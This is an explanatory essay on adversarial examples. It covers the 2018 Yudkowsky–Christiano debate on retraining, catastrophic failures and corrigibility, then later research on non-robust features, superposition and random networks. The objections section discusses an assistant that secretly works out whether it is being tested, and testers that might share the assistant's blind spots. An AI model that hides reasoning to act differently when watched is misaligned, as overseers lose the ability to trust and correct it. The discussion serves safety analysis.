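"Squiggle" later took on a second meaning in AI safety. A "squiggle maximizer" is a hypothetical AI that fills the universe with some tiny, worthless shape because its goal happens to favour that shape. (The FAQ uses the older name, "paperclip maximizer".) These squiggles are physical objects that the AI aims to make, whereas the squiggles in the 2018 comment are flaws in a learned function. An AI could have many such flaws without aiming to make anything, or could carry out a worthless goal without error.

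### Retraining, and failures that nobody can undo

Christiano replied that he did not really know what Yudkowsky meant by squiggles. He agreed that models can do badly on inputs unlike their training data, and that there is no reason to expect a system trained on normal inputs to perform well when a powerful search feeds it strange ones. He proposed instead to train the system on the strange inputs it actually generated. As the system changed, it would generate new inputs, and he would keep training it on those until the process settled down.

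This works only if people can tolerate the errors that occur along the way. Christiano thought the harder problem was a model whose mistake immediately dismantles the mechanism meant to correct it, leaving no chance to train it again. He called a failure "catastrophic" if people could never recover from it, even if it happened in the laboratory, and he wanted a model that never fails in this way on any input.

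He did not think this required an exact copy of the intended behaviour. Labelling every picture correctly requires a model to reproduce a complicated boundary, but a model that only has to avoid irrecoverable harm can stay far from the boundary and refuse anything near it. Many different models would meet this requirement, and developers could use training to look for a useful one among them. The FAQ makes the same point less formally, quoting Christiano's remark that an AI needs only the "vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that they would not approve of being killed.

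Christiano hoped that doing a task while keeping a wide margin from catastrophe would not be much harder for a model than doing the task alone. He also hoped that people could train models to keep this margin, which requires distinguishing models that always keep it from those that would fail catastrophically on some input.

How much a margin helps depends on how steeply the learned function changes. Suppose a is the harm an action would do, where 1 or more is irrecoverable, and b is a feature that is always zero in the training data. The model has learned to estimate harm as a + 10b. If it refuses only actions with an estimate of at least 1, any negative b lets through an action with a harm of exactly 1. If it refuses everything with an estimate of at least 0.2, that action gets through only when b is below −0.08. The margin is 0.8 in the estimate but only 0.08 in the input, because the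 estimate changes ten times as fast as b. The margin protects well against small accidental errors but much less against a search that can change b. For more protection, training also has to make the function less steep, which is the second part of Christiano's hope.

Yudkowsky also doubted that corrigibility was easy to learn. He compared it to the belief that 51, which is 3 times 17, is a prime number. A superintelligent AI could presumably hold that belief permanently and act on it without any other defect, but he thought training on examples would be very unlikely to produce such an AI, because almost everything else it learned would conflict with the belief. He thought deference to people was unnatural in the same way, because nearly any detailed way of thinking leads away from it. Christiano's margin requires a model to be safe on every input, so if Yudkowsky was right about this, the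 "easy" property may be as hard to learn as the complicated one.

On adversarial examples themselves, Christiano guessed that it takes a bigger network to label all small changes to natural images correctly than to label most of them correctly. He thought networks in 2018 were too small, or had too little data, to do the harder task. A big enough network with enough data, trained on inputs altered to raise the loss (adversarial training), "would probably be robust to adversarial perturbations". He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

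In the earlier, small-scale concentric spheres experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, more data led the simpler network to a correct rule, which supports Christiano's guess. But ordinary training also worsened weights that had started out perfect, so having enough capacity did not ensure that training would produce a good network.

### Online regret

Christiano's case for retraining rests on an idea from learning theory called online regret. A learner answers a sequence of questions, and after each answer it learns its loss, say 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Regret is the difference between the learner's total loss and the total loss of the best single model in some comparison class, chosen with hindsight:

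regret = (total loss of the learner) − (total loss of the best model in the class)

A regret bound guarantees that this difference stays below some limit. If the limit grows more slowly than the number of questions, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best model or falls below it. The guarantee holds wherever the questions come from, even if they change over time or an adversary chooses them.

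One standard method keeps a list of N models and gives more weight to those that have done well. Over T questions its expected regret is at most √(T ln N / 2). With a million models and 10,000 questions, the bound is about 263, or 2.6 per cent of the questions. With a million questions it is about 2,628, or 0.26 per cent. A commenter in the thread worried that for a very large class of models the learner would have to see an impossible number of losses. Christiano replied that the bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. A million yes-or-no settings allow 2^1,000,000 models, but by the formula above, about 3.5 billion questions are enough to bring the average regret down to 1 per cent. When the learner sees only the loss of the answer it gave, the bound is higher by an amount that depends on how many options it must try before it gets a useful signal.

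Nobody had proved a bound like this for large neural networks, but Christiano claimed that the empirical evidence so far was consistent with gradient descent behaving "de facto" as if it had one.

Regret also explains why Christiano brought up capacity, because it compares the learner only with the best model in its class. If no network of a given size can label all the altered pictures correctly, even the best one makes many errors, and a learner with no regret can make just as many. When the commenter asked about this, Christiano agreed that one also has to argue that some model in the class performs well. Retraining on adversarial examples can remove them only if the class contains a network without them, and his guess about size and data is that it does.

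### Objections in the thread

A regret bound limits the total number of errors but not when they happen. The same commenter gave the example of a model whose regret is 1,000 below the proven limit, which could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly without breaking the guarantee. In the example above, a learner with a regret of 1,628 after a million questions has this much slack. The commenter had first asked whether training could use up the slack before deployment. Christiano called this "extremely infeasible", because nobody knows the exact limit and finding every mistake would take perfect adversarial training.

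Christiano accepted that a run of 1,000 bad answers was possible. His remedy was to ask at least 1,001 times, which would still be a tiny part of training. This works only for questions that can be asked repeatedly in a laboratory. Christiano pointed out that once the system was in use, it could perform arbitrarily badly until corrective data arrived, which would usually be too late after a catastrophe. The commenter added that human feedback might be far too slow for an AI that thinks much faster than people. Christiano agreed that the remaining errors could occur at any time after deployment, as with any machine-learning system. He was still fairly optimistic that the process could reduce people's role to answering very simple questions, or remove it altogether, and gave this a chance of more than 50 per cent if his method worked at all.

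So he wanted to rely on average performance in a *tester* rather than in the finished assistant. The tester searches for an input on which the assistant would behave badly. If it misses a flaw in 10 per cent of its searches, that is much less serious than an assistant misbehaving on 10 per cent of its inputs. If the searches were independent, six of them would all miss the flaw only once in a million times.

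The independence is doubtful. The commenter pointed out that a tester could do well on every assistant except the one that matters. Christiano answered that about half of the tester's training would be on the current assistant, so failing there would greatly lower the tester's average performance. People could also freeze an assistant that seemed sound and test it for much longer. But repeated searches by one tester may keep missing the same flaw. A tester trained in much the same way as the assistant might share its blind spots, as separately trained image classifiers often do.

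Christiano answered this kind of worry by proposing to give the tester advantages that the assistant's ordinary inputs lack. The tester could set the assistant's internal values directly, follow gradients through it, or look inside it for signs of dangerous reasoning. Its job could also be easier, such as finding anything that looks remotely suspicious. Adversarial-example research gives this part of the plan some support, because attackers with access to gradients find errors that random testing misses, next to almost every photograph. A search that finds no errors is weaker evidence, because there may be errors it cannot reach.

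Another objection concerned an assistant that uses 99 per cent of its thinking to behave well and a hidden 1 per cent to work out whether it is still being tested. Christiano replied that he thought testing could succeed if testers were much more likely to find a dangerous input during training than the assistant was to encounter one in use. How much more likely would depend on how strongly training favoured such assistants.

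A commenter objected that the wide safety margin seemed incompatible with using AI for large tasks such as helping to prevent nuclear war. One can divide a large task into many small decisions and tolerate a few bad ones if the mistakes are independent. If 11 copies of a model vote and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000, but if they all make the same mistakes, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The commenter thought that errors in an AI's picture of the world would be shared, and that avoiding catastrophe was part of all its reasoning rather than a task that one could isolate.

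Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve networks and found that examples made for just one of them could usually fool the average, which supports the worry about shared mistakes. The FAQ partly answers the objection by saying that people also make subtle mistakes that add up, and that the plan only tries to prevent assistants from *trying* to cause a catastrophe. This is a much narrower goal. An assistant that means well would meet it even if it shared one bad misjudgement with all its copies.

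One participant put the objection more mathematically. Christiano's two requirements amount to maximising average performance minus the worst catastrophe on any input. But many tasks do not break down into separately scored steps. One wrong character can crash a 1,000-character program. If a model gets each character right 99.9 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it writes the whole program correctly only 37 per cent of the time. Christiano replied that avoiding catastrophe was not meant to solve this problem. He left it to the overseer, who could penalise the first mistake more heavily, and thought the difficulty mattered only if an unsafe competitor could avoid it.

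### What each side predicted

Part of the disagreement was about how research tends to go. Yudkowsky expected that making any such scheme work would be a long struggle, which he called "Project Chaos and Software Despair". He doubted that complicated ideas about AIs training AIs would work within the first ten attempts, or within six months of extra effort.

Yudkowsky compared this with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. He argued that if Christiano's hopes were realistic, GANs would have worked almost on the first try and become stable within six months. Christiano replied that by Goodfellow's own account the first GAN worked on the night he thought of it, and that the method was unstable in roughly the ways one would expect from theory. Christiano would be content if alignment went the same way. They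 agreed on most of the facts about GANs, so the example did little to settle the matter.

Christiano's own comparison was a cryptography library. Making the library work takes effort, and so do the first few increases in scale. After that, people can run the same algorithms with larger security settings as computers get faster. He thought there was more than a one in three chance that alignment is a problem of this kind, and understood Yudkowsky to put the chance below one in ten.

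| Subject | Yudkowsky's prediction | Christiano's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Removing adversarial examples | When people try to build AGI with machine learning, no competitive supervised method using gradient descent will lack squiggles that a powerful intelligence can find | With enough capacity and data, adversarial training will probably make networks robust |
| Effect of scale | No available amount of computing power will be enough by itself | Labelling all altered images correctly takes a larger network, and more data, than labelling most of them |
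| Inputs from a system's own search | The search will produce strange inputs that can break the intended behaviour | Continued training on those inputs will keep average performance good |
| Avoiding irrecoverable failures | Learning to defer to people is unnatural and hard | Keeping a wide margin should not make the task much harder to learn |
| Effort over time | Long and chaotic, with little chance of success in the first attempts | A good chance that the extra work stays small as AI improves |

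The claims in the first two rows could both be right if robustness required a network too large to build. Christiano did not say how much capacity and data would be enough, and Yudkowsky ruled out only the amounts that anyone could have. Yudkowsky also set a harder test, because an intelligent adversary need not keep every colour value within 8/255 of the original. A network that withstood all attacks within that limit would confirm Christiano's guess for small changes, but it could still have squiggles elsewhere. If larger networks with more data and adversarial training stopped improving while small changes still fooled them, that would count directly against Christiano's guess.

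## From 2019: adversarial examples as useful patterns that people do not see

Yudkowsky and Christiano both treated adversarial examples as defects in the network. In May 2019 Andrew Ilyas and five colleagues at MIT argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples come from the data. Photographs contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that predict the label, in new images as well as in the training set. A network can therefore score well by relying on these patterns, but an attacker can reverse them with a small change to the image.

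### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training distribution. Suppose there are two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

Here E is the average over the training distribution. A feature is robustly useful if this remains true when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to every input:

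E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second, even with γ = 0.

For example, let birds be +1 and bicycles −1, and suppose that a picture has only two relevant measurements. The first, a, describes the visible shape and averages 1 for birds and −1 for bicycles, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The second, b, is the strength of a faint pattern spread over all the pixels and averages 0.1 for birds and −0.1 for bicycles, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each class. If both follow normal distributions, the sign of a gives the right label 84 per cent of the time and the sign of b 98 per cent. After scaling, the usefulness of a is 0.71 and that of b is 0.89. If an attacker can move the picture by an L2 distance of 0.5, these usefulness values fall to 0.35 for a and −3.6 for b, so b is the better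 predictor but is not robust.

Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so nothing in it favours a. If a and b vary independently within each class, the most accurate rule is the sign of a + 40b, which is right 98.7 per cent of the time. The large weight on b makes this rule more accurate, whereas the large weight in the earlier rule, the sign of a + 10b, was arbitrary because b was always zero in the data.

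Ilyas and colleagues proved a more general version of this for two classes with normal distributions. A classifier fitted to such data measures a change relative to how much the data vary in that direction, while the limit on the attacker's change is the same in every direction. This mismatch makes the classifier vulnerable. For a fixed total variance, the damage is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction.

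### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether real photographs contain such patterns, the team trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and attacked it on every training image. Each attack aimed at a chosen wrong class and could move the image by an L2 distance of at most 0.5. The team then relabelled each altered image with its target class, so a photograph of a bird with an invisible change towards "truck" would be labelled "truck". They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

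The researchers chose the wrong class in two ways. In one version they picked it at random, so the new label had almost no connection with what a person sees in the picture. In the other they always replaced each class with the next one on the list, so a learner that relied on visible content would be systematically wrong. They repeated both versions on a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect.

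| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered and relabelled, random wrong class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered and relabelled, fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The birds and bicycles show how a network trained only on wrong labels can do better. An attacked bird has a shape value near 1 but a faint-pattern value, b, near −0.1, and its label is "bicycle". An attacked bicycle has the opposite values and the label "bird". The new network could learn that bird shapes mean "bicycle", which would make it wrong on untouched photographs. It could also learn that a negative b means "bicycle", which is true of untouched photographs too.

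In the fixed-substitute version, the new CIFAR-10 network gave unaltered test images their correct label 43.7 per cent of the time and the substitute label 16.2 per cent of the time. It had mostly learned the faint patterns, even though the visible ones also predicted its training labels. When the team instead made the altered images by attacking a network that had trained on attacked images, the figures were 5.8 and 65.5 per cent. Attacks on that network evidently put few useful faint patterns into the images, so the new network learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

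### The robustified dataset

In the converse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. They took a network made robust by adversarial training and used the layer just before its output as a summary of what it had detected in an image. For each training image x, they started from a different image, chosen at random, changed it by gradient descent until its summary nearly matched that of x, and gave the result x's label. Because they had chosen the starting image without regard to that label, whatever remained of the image should not help to predict the label. They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images without adversarial training. As a control, they also rebuilt the images using an ordinary network's summary.

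| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on unaltered test images | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

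Ordinary gradient descent thus produced a partly robust network when the data changed. This rules out the idea that the usual training method makes networks fragile regardless of the dataset. Changing the data alone achieved roughly 56 per cent of the improvement from adversarial training at the smaller budget, and 31 per cent at the larger one.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. They found a robust accuracy of 18.9 per cent at the larger budget, not far below the original figure, and 12.4 per cent in one comparison within an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The rebuilt images make a network more robust, but much less than adversarial training does.

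### Shared patterns and shared errors

If the patterns belong to the data, separately trained networks will tend to learn the same ones, and a change that reverses a pattern for one network will reverse it for the others. This would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, as Szegedy and colleagues first observed in 2013. Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training five network designs on relabelled images made by attacking a ResNet-50, a common image network. The designs that learned most from those images were also, when trained in the ordinary way, fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

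*Ironing Out the Squiggles* uses the transfer of adversarial examples between networks to question the natural view that a trained network is like a hastily written program, which passes its tests but has bugs in cases the tests did not cover. Two networks trained on the same data could easily learn the same regularity, but two people writing programs in haste would be unlikely to introduce the same bug.

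### A correct inference with an unintended answer

The bird and bicycle example also shows how this account changes the squiggle reading. A typical bird has a = 1 and b = 0.1. Moving b to −0.1 is a change of length 0.2. If that change is spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, each value moves by about one of the 255 steps in an image file, which nobody would see. The best rule now gives 1 − 4 = −3, so it answers "bicycle".

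The network's answer is right according to the training distribution. The picture's value of b is four standard deviations from the average for birds, while its value of a is two from the average for bicycles. If the classes are equally common, a picture with these values is about 400 times as likely to be a bicycle as a bird. Someone who knew the distribution exactly, but not what people mean by "bird", would give the same answer as the network.

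The makers wanted the network to go by the bird's shape, but nothing in the data showed that they preferred this rule to one that also used the faint pattern, and the second rule scored better. Errors of this kind therefore don't come from a poor fit to the data. More data corrected the simple network on the concentric spheres, but here it would only determine the weight of 40 more precisely.

Yudkowsky's claim still holds in a changed form. The learned labelling still departs from the intended one at an input that looks ordinary to people. In the example, the input is even fairly typical of the training distribution, though as a bicycle, which is the wrong class, since about 2 per cent of bicycles have a shape value at least that bird-like. Real attacks usually disturb other fine statistics as well, which is why the density model of Song and colleagues gave the resulting inputs low scores.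 The word "squiggle" fits less well, because it suggests an accidental wiggle in an otherwise faithful curve, and here the curve follows the data closely.

### Whether visible patterns leaked into the relabelled images

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the work, with replies by its authors. One comment concerned the random version of the relabelling experiment. A small change to an image can't reverse a visible, robust pattern, but it can strengthen the pattern slightly. If the random labels start out unrelated to the visible content, pushing every image even slightly towards its new label creates a weak connection between the two that a network could learn.

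Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with ten features from a robust linear classifier. A linear model trained on only these features of the random version classified 23.5 per cent of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, a substantial part of the full network's 63.3 per cent. Goh regarded this result as a weak lower bound. Training on the same features of the fixed-substitute version gave only 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The fixed version is therefore the better evidence, and Goh found it plausible that non-robust features produced most of the accuracy of the network trained on it.

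Two comments pointed out a weakness in the formal definition. Goh (2019) observed in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that the sum of a useless, fragile measurement and a useful, robust one can count as a useful, non-robust feature. The earlier rule a + 10b meets the definition in this way, although b has no connection with the label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted the point in *Discussion and Author Responses* but argued that their experiment rules out this explanation of the results. An attack on such a feature would alter only the useless part. In the fixed-substitute version, the useful part would then have taught the new network the wrong label, and the network would have failed on ordinary test images.

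### Learning from a network's own mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even when the images have no adversarial changes. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, had it label all 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, along with the wrong labels. A new network trained on these images classified 49.7 per cent of the ordinary test set correctly. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothing. A second network, trained only on these pictures and labels, classified 91 per cent of real digits correctly.

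Wallace concluded that all these experiments are forms of distillation, in which one network learns to copy another from its outputs. The wrong labels contain information about the network that produced them, and that network had learned from correct labels. Engstrom and colleagues replied that copying useful features is what they had proposed. If a half-trained network labels a horse on a green background a "frog", a network that learns from this mistake will connect green with frogs, which often helps it recognize real frogs.

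Both sides can be right about how the information reaches the new network. Wallace's results do not contradict the central claim that the attacks in the relabelling experiment altered something useful. But they show that good accuracy after training on wrong labels is not enough to establish that claim, because the unaltered parts of an image can also carry information about the first network. A more decisive test would compare two sets of altered images that the first network labels in the same way but that differ in what a new network learns from them.

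### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made such a set. The attack searched for changes that would fool the target network while ten other networks with the same design still gave the right answer. To do this, it lowered the sum of the target's loss for the wrong class and the other networks' average loss for the true class. With an L-infinity limit of 8/255 on the changes, it succeeded on 98.6 per cent of images.

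| L-infinity budget 8/255 | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary test images after training on the relabelled images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Agreement with the fixed substitute labels after the same training | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The target network gave both sets of images the intended labels. However, a new network learned much about correctly labelled photographs only when it was trained on the images from the ordinary attack. When trained on Nakkiran's images, it learned to give the visible content the wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues noted that it is too general to say the new network copies the target network's answers, because that explanation does not predict this difference.

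The same results show that the feature account does not explain every adversarial example. Almost every photograph also has a nearby adversarial example that exploits a peculiarity of one network. Nakkiran called these errors bugs, and concluded that whether one finds bugs or features depends on how one searches. Networks also do not always prefer non-robust features. Even with the ordinary attack, the network in this setting learned the visible content better than the faint patterns, by 40.4 to 23.7 per cent, while Ilyas and colleagues had found the reverse with a different network and a smaller L2 budget.

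Nakkiran's second example uses data without useful faint patterns. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight noise in every pixel, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple rule could still classify the pictures correctly after changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test picture. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

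Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such errors exist, and said they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to features or to the dataset alone. They claimed that repairing the bugs would not be enough. They also plotted Nakkiran's images on their earlier comparison of transfer and learning, and found that the images followed the same trend. The images hardly transferred to other models, and models trained on them learned hardly anything.

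This matters for squiggles because a second network can expose an error peculiar to the first but will often repeat one that networks share. Nakkiran's attack failed on new networks 99 times out of 100, so checking against another network would have caught nearly all of its adversarial examples. The ordinary attack would have fooled both networks about half the time.

### When the training objective changes

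Li and colleagues asked whether the faint patterns are useful for anything besides predicting labels. They built one set of images restricted to robust features and another restricted to non-robust features, much as in the robustified dataset. They trained networks on each set with three objectives that do not use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise two altered copies of one picture as related, masked-image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. The team then froze each network and trained a simple linear classifier on its internal summary of each picture.

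They divided the resulting accuracy by the same objective's accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across all the objectives was 0.791 for robust features but 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, non-robust features had a ratio of 0.645 with ordinary labelled training but only 0.141 with a diffusion model. The ratios for robust features were 0.880 and 0.861, respectively.

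Adversarial examples followed a similar pattern. They transferred well between networks of three different designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained with different objectives. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training rather than "real" features.

This finding narrows the original claim without refuting it. Ilyas and colleagues had defined usefulness as correlation with the label, and a pattern can correlate with the label without helping a model fill in a missing patch. In the example of birds and bicycles, the faint pattern accounts for only 0.6 per cent of the total variance, so learning it helps a model predict the labels but does little to help it reconstruct the picture. The finding counts against the idea that any good learner would discover these patterns, and it shows that transfer depends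 on a shared task as well as on shared data.

### Features that overlap inside the network

Some researchers look for the cause of adversarial examples inside the network, in superposition, where a network stores more concepts in a layer than the layer has dimensions. They use "feature" more narrowly than Ilyas and colleagues do, to mean a concept stored as a direction in the layer's activity. These directions overlap, but they usually interfere with each other only slightly if few concepts are present in any one picture.

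An attacker can make the interference add up. Suppose 50 unrelated concepts each overlap with "bicycle" by 0.1. Activating one of them by 0.1 raises the bicycle score by 0.01, but activating all 50 by that amount raises it by 0.5. Natural pictures almost never activate such a combination, so training does little to prevent this.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggested that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data caused the networks to store more of them, and vulnerability rose almost in step with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for one type of attack. Adversarial training lowered both. To explain the relabelling experiment, they proposed that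 an attack activates mixtures of useful internal features, so a network that trains on attacked images can learn those features.

For real photographs, Gorton and Lewis relied on indirect evidence from sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust ImageNet networks more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of one network, an attack in many small steps raised the average number of active directions from 126 to 351. A one-step attack raised it only to 128, so a large increase is not necessary for every attack. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that nobody has ruled out other influences on reconstruction accuracy, which limits what this measure can show about superposition.

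Stevinson and colleagues could measure the overlap directly in their artificial task. Each input consisted of evidence for several classes, and the correct label was the class with the most evidence, so they could recompute the label after any change. The network had to pass this information through a narrow layer. Successful attacks closely matched the direction calculated from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0. When the layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With a two-dimensional layer, robust accuracy fell from 98.7 per cent to 11.1 per cent as the number of classes per dimension rose from one to four.

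The same setting explains transfer more precisely. When evidence for each class occurred independently, networks with different random starts arranged their directions differently, and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. Correlations between pairs of classes raised this to 33 per cent. A correlation pattern that linked all the classes forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98 per cent transferred. Patterns in the data can thus lead networks to make the same errors by determining which concepts overlap, even if the attacker's change is not itself a useful pattern.

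In image classifiers the evidence is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the output of networks trained on CIFAR-10. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps predicted well how an attack would affect the classes it was not aimed at (a correlation of 0.89), but with ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16. The wider layer raised accuracy on ordinary images from 58 to 89 per cent, but robust accuracy within 2/255 rose only from 11.5 to 13.8 per cent. They took this as a sign that the vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. It also means that reducing the overlap in the final layer left most of the vulnerability in place. Overlap in earlier layers may account for some of the rest, but they tested only the final one.

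### Whether robust networks store fewer features

If superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, adversarial training should reduce it, but Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it sometimes increases superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders, but calculated each feature's share of the total activity and took the exponential of the entropy of these shares as the number of effective features. Four equally active features give a count of 4, and if they occupy two units, the layer has two effective features per unit. Across several network designs and three image datasets, networks with ample capacity for a simple task gained effective features under adversarial training while becoming more robust, whereas networks with a hard task or little capacity lost them. The number of stored features alone therefore can't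 explain robustness, though how they overlap still might.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) connected the two meanings of "feature" in a small artificial network like that of Gorton and Lewis. Of its 100 input features, 30 were strong, representing robust features, and 70 were weak, representing non-robust ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested. Ordinary training made it drop none at the two highest levels. On this account, robust networks show less superposition because they have dropped the non-robust features and have fewer features to store.

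The experiment's design made that result more likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the loss was squared error, so dropping a weak feature raised the loss about 900 times less than dropping a strong one. The task was also reconstruction, so there were no labels for a weak feature to predict. Elimadi acknowledges that the experiment only approximates the original distinction and proposes testing the idea in real networks.

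### How much each account explains

Nobody has measured what percentage of adversarial examples each cause produces, and the explanations overlap too much for a simple division. A network can store a direction because of a faint pattern in the data, for example, while overlap with other directions makes that direction easy to disturb. The experiments put better limits on what would remain if one cause disappeared. Nakkiran's attack would still find an error specific to one network close to nearly every CIFAR-10 image, even if networks shared no patterns. If those network-specific errors disappeared instead, ordinary attacks would still find changes that fool separately trained networks, in 52 per cent of cases at 8/255 and 82 per cent with a large L2 budget of 2.5.

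The share due to superposition is the least certain. Superposition alone can cause all the errors in a task built to isolate it, but Stevinson and colleagues say that it is not necessary for such errors and may matter most where capacity is limited. Gorton and Lewis concede that they cannot estimate its contribution in real networks until someone finds a way to change the superposition there and measure the effect on robustness.

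## From 2020: what the architecture and gradient descent each contribute

Yudkowsky attributes squiggles to gradient descent. One way to test this is to look at networks before training. If a tiny change to the input changes an untrained network's answer, some of the fragility comes from the architecture (the layers and the units' activation function) and the random initial weights.

### Networks with random weights

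An untrained network has not learned any correct answers, so "adversarial" here means only that a small change to the input flips the sign of the output. The simplest case is a linear score w·x with d random weights of variance 1/d. In high dimensions a random w is nearly perpendicular to any given x, so the score is small, typically about |x|/√d. Because w has a length of about 1, the distance from x to the boundary where the score is zero is also about |x|/√d. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 colour values, that distance is 1.8 per cent of |x|. If the values have a root-mean-square of 0.5, the change has an L2 length of 0.5, the same as the maximum allowed in the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues.

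In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Daniely and Schacham proved that deep ReLU networks with random weights are vulnerable to small perturbations. For any fixed input x of dimension d, following the gradient flips the network's output within a distance of order |x|/√d, up to a logarithmic factor, with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. It assumes nothing about the data, so the result holds even where another classifier would be perfectly robust. Fawzi, Shafahi and their colleagues, by contrast, derived fragility from the distribution of the inputs.

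The proof scales the input to length √d, which makes the output at most about √(ln d) in size. Near the input, the network is a product of its weight matrices with the columns for inactive units deleted. Daniely and Schacham showed that a random matrix that greatly reduces the dimension still reaches every direction of its output space after losing a large share of its columns, so no layer can shrink the gradient to almost nothing. This holds at every point within a distance of order √(ln d), because moving that far switches off only a few of the clearly active units. If the gradient is at least c all along a path that follows it for a length of √(ln d)/c, the output changes by at least √(ln d), which is enough to change its sign.

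In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) dropped the requirement that layers get narrower and proved that one gradient step is enough for networks with one hidden layer of k units. With ReLU units, k must be somewhat larger than the input dimension d but not close to exponential in d. With smooth activations, only the upper limit applies. For an input of length √d, the output and the gradient are both about 1 in size. With a smooth activation, moving a distance r changes the gradient by only about r/√d, ignoring constants and logarithms. For d = 3,072, a step of length 1 changes it by about 2 per cent, so the function is nearly linear over the distance needed to bring its output to zero.

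They also tried this on 100 random networks with 100 inputs each. With one hidden layer and d and k above 50, a step along the gradient flipped every output. The same happened with up to six hidden layers once d and k were large enough. These results confirm the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues for untrained networks, but not for trained ones, in which Sotoudeh and Thakur found large changes of slope between an image and its adversarial copy.

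Later proofs relaxed the assumptions. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) covers ReLU networks of any fixed depth whose layer widths are polynomially related, and again attributes their fragility to their being nearly linear. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to other activation functions. The change needed to the input becomes negligible relative to the input's size as the input dimension d grows.

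All of these networks are fully connected, whereas most image classifiers have been convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. In February 2026 Daniely and Mehalel, in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a bound of the same order, |x|/√d, for random convolutional networks. If no input value exceeds 1 in size, one gradient step of bounded length flips the output with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The theorem requires a fixed depth, a smooth activation (which excludes the plain ReLU) and layers that do not widen too much. An earlier proof for convolutional networks, from 2025, did not restrict width, but it needed a larger change to the input and gave no way to find that change.

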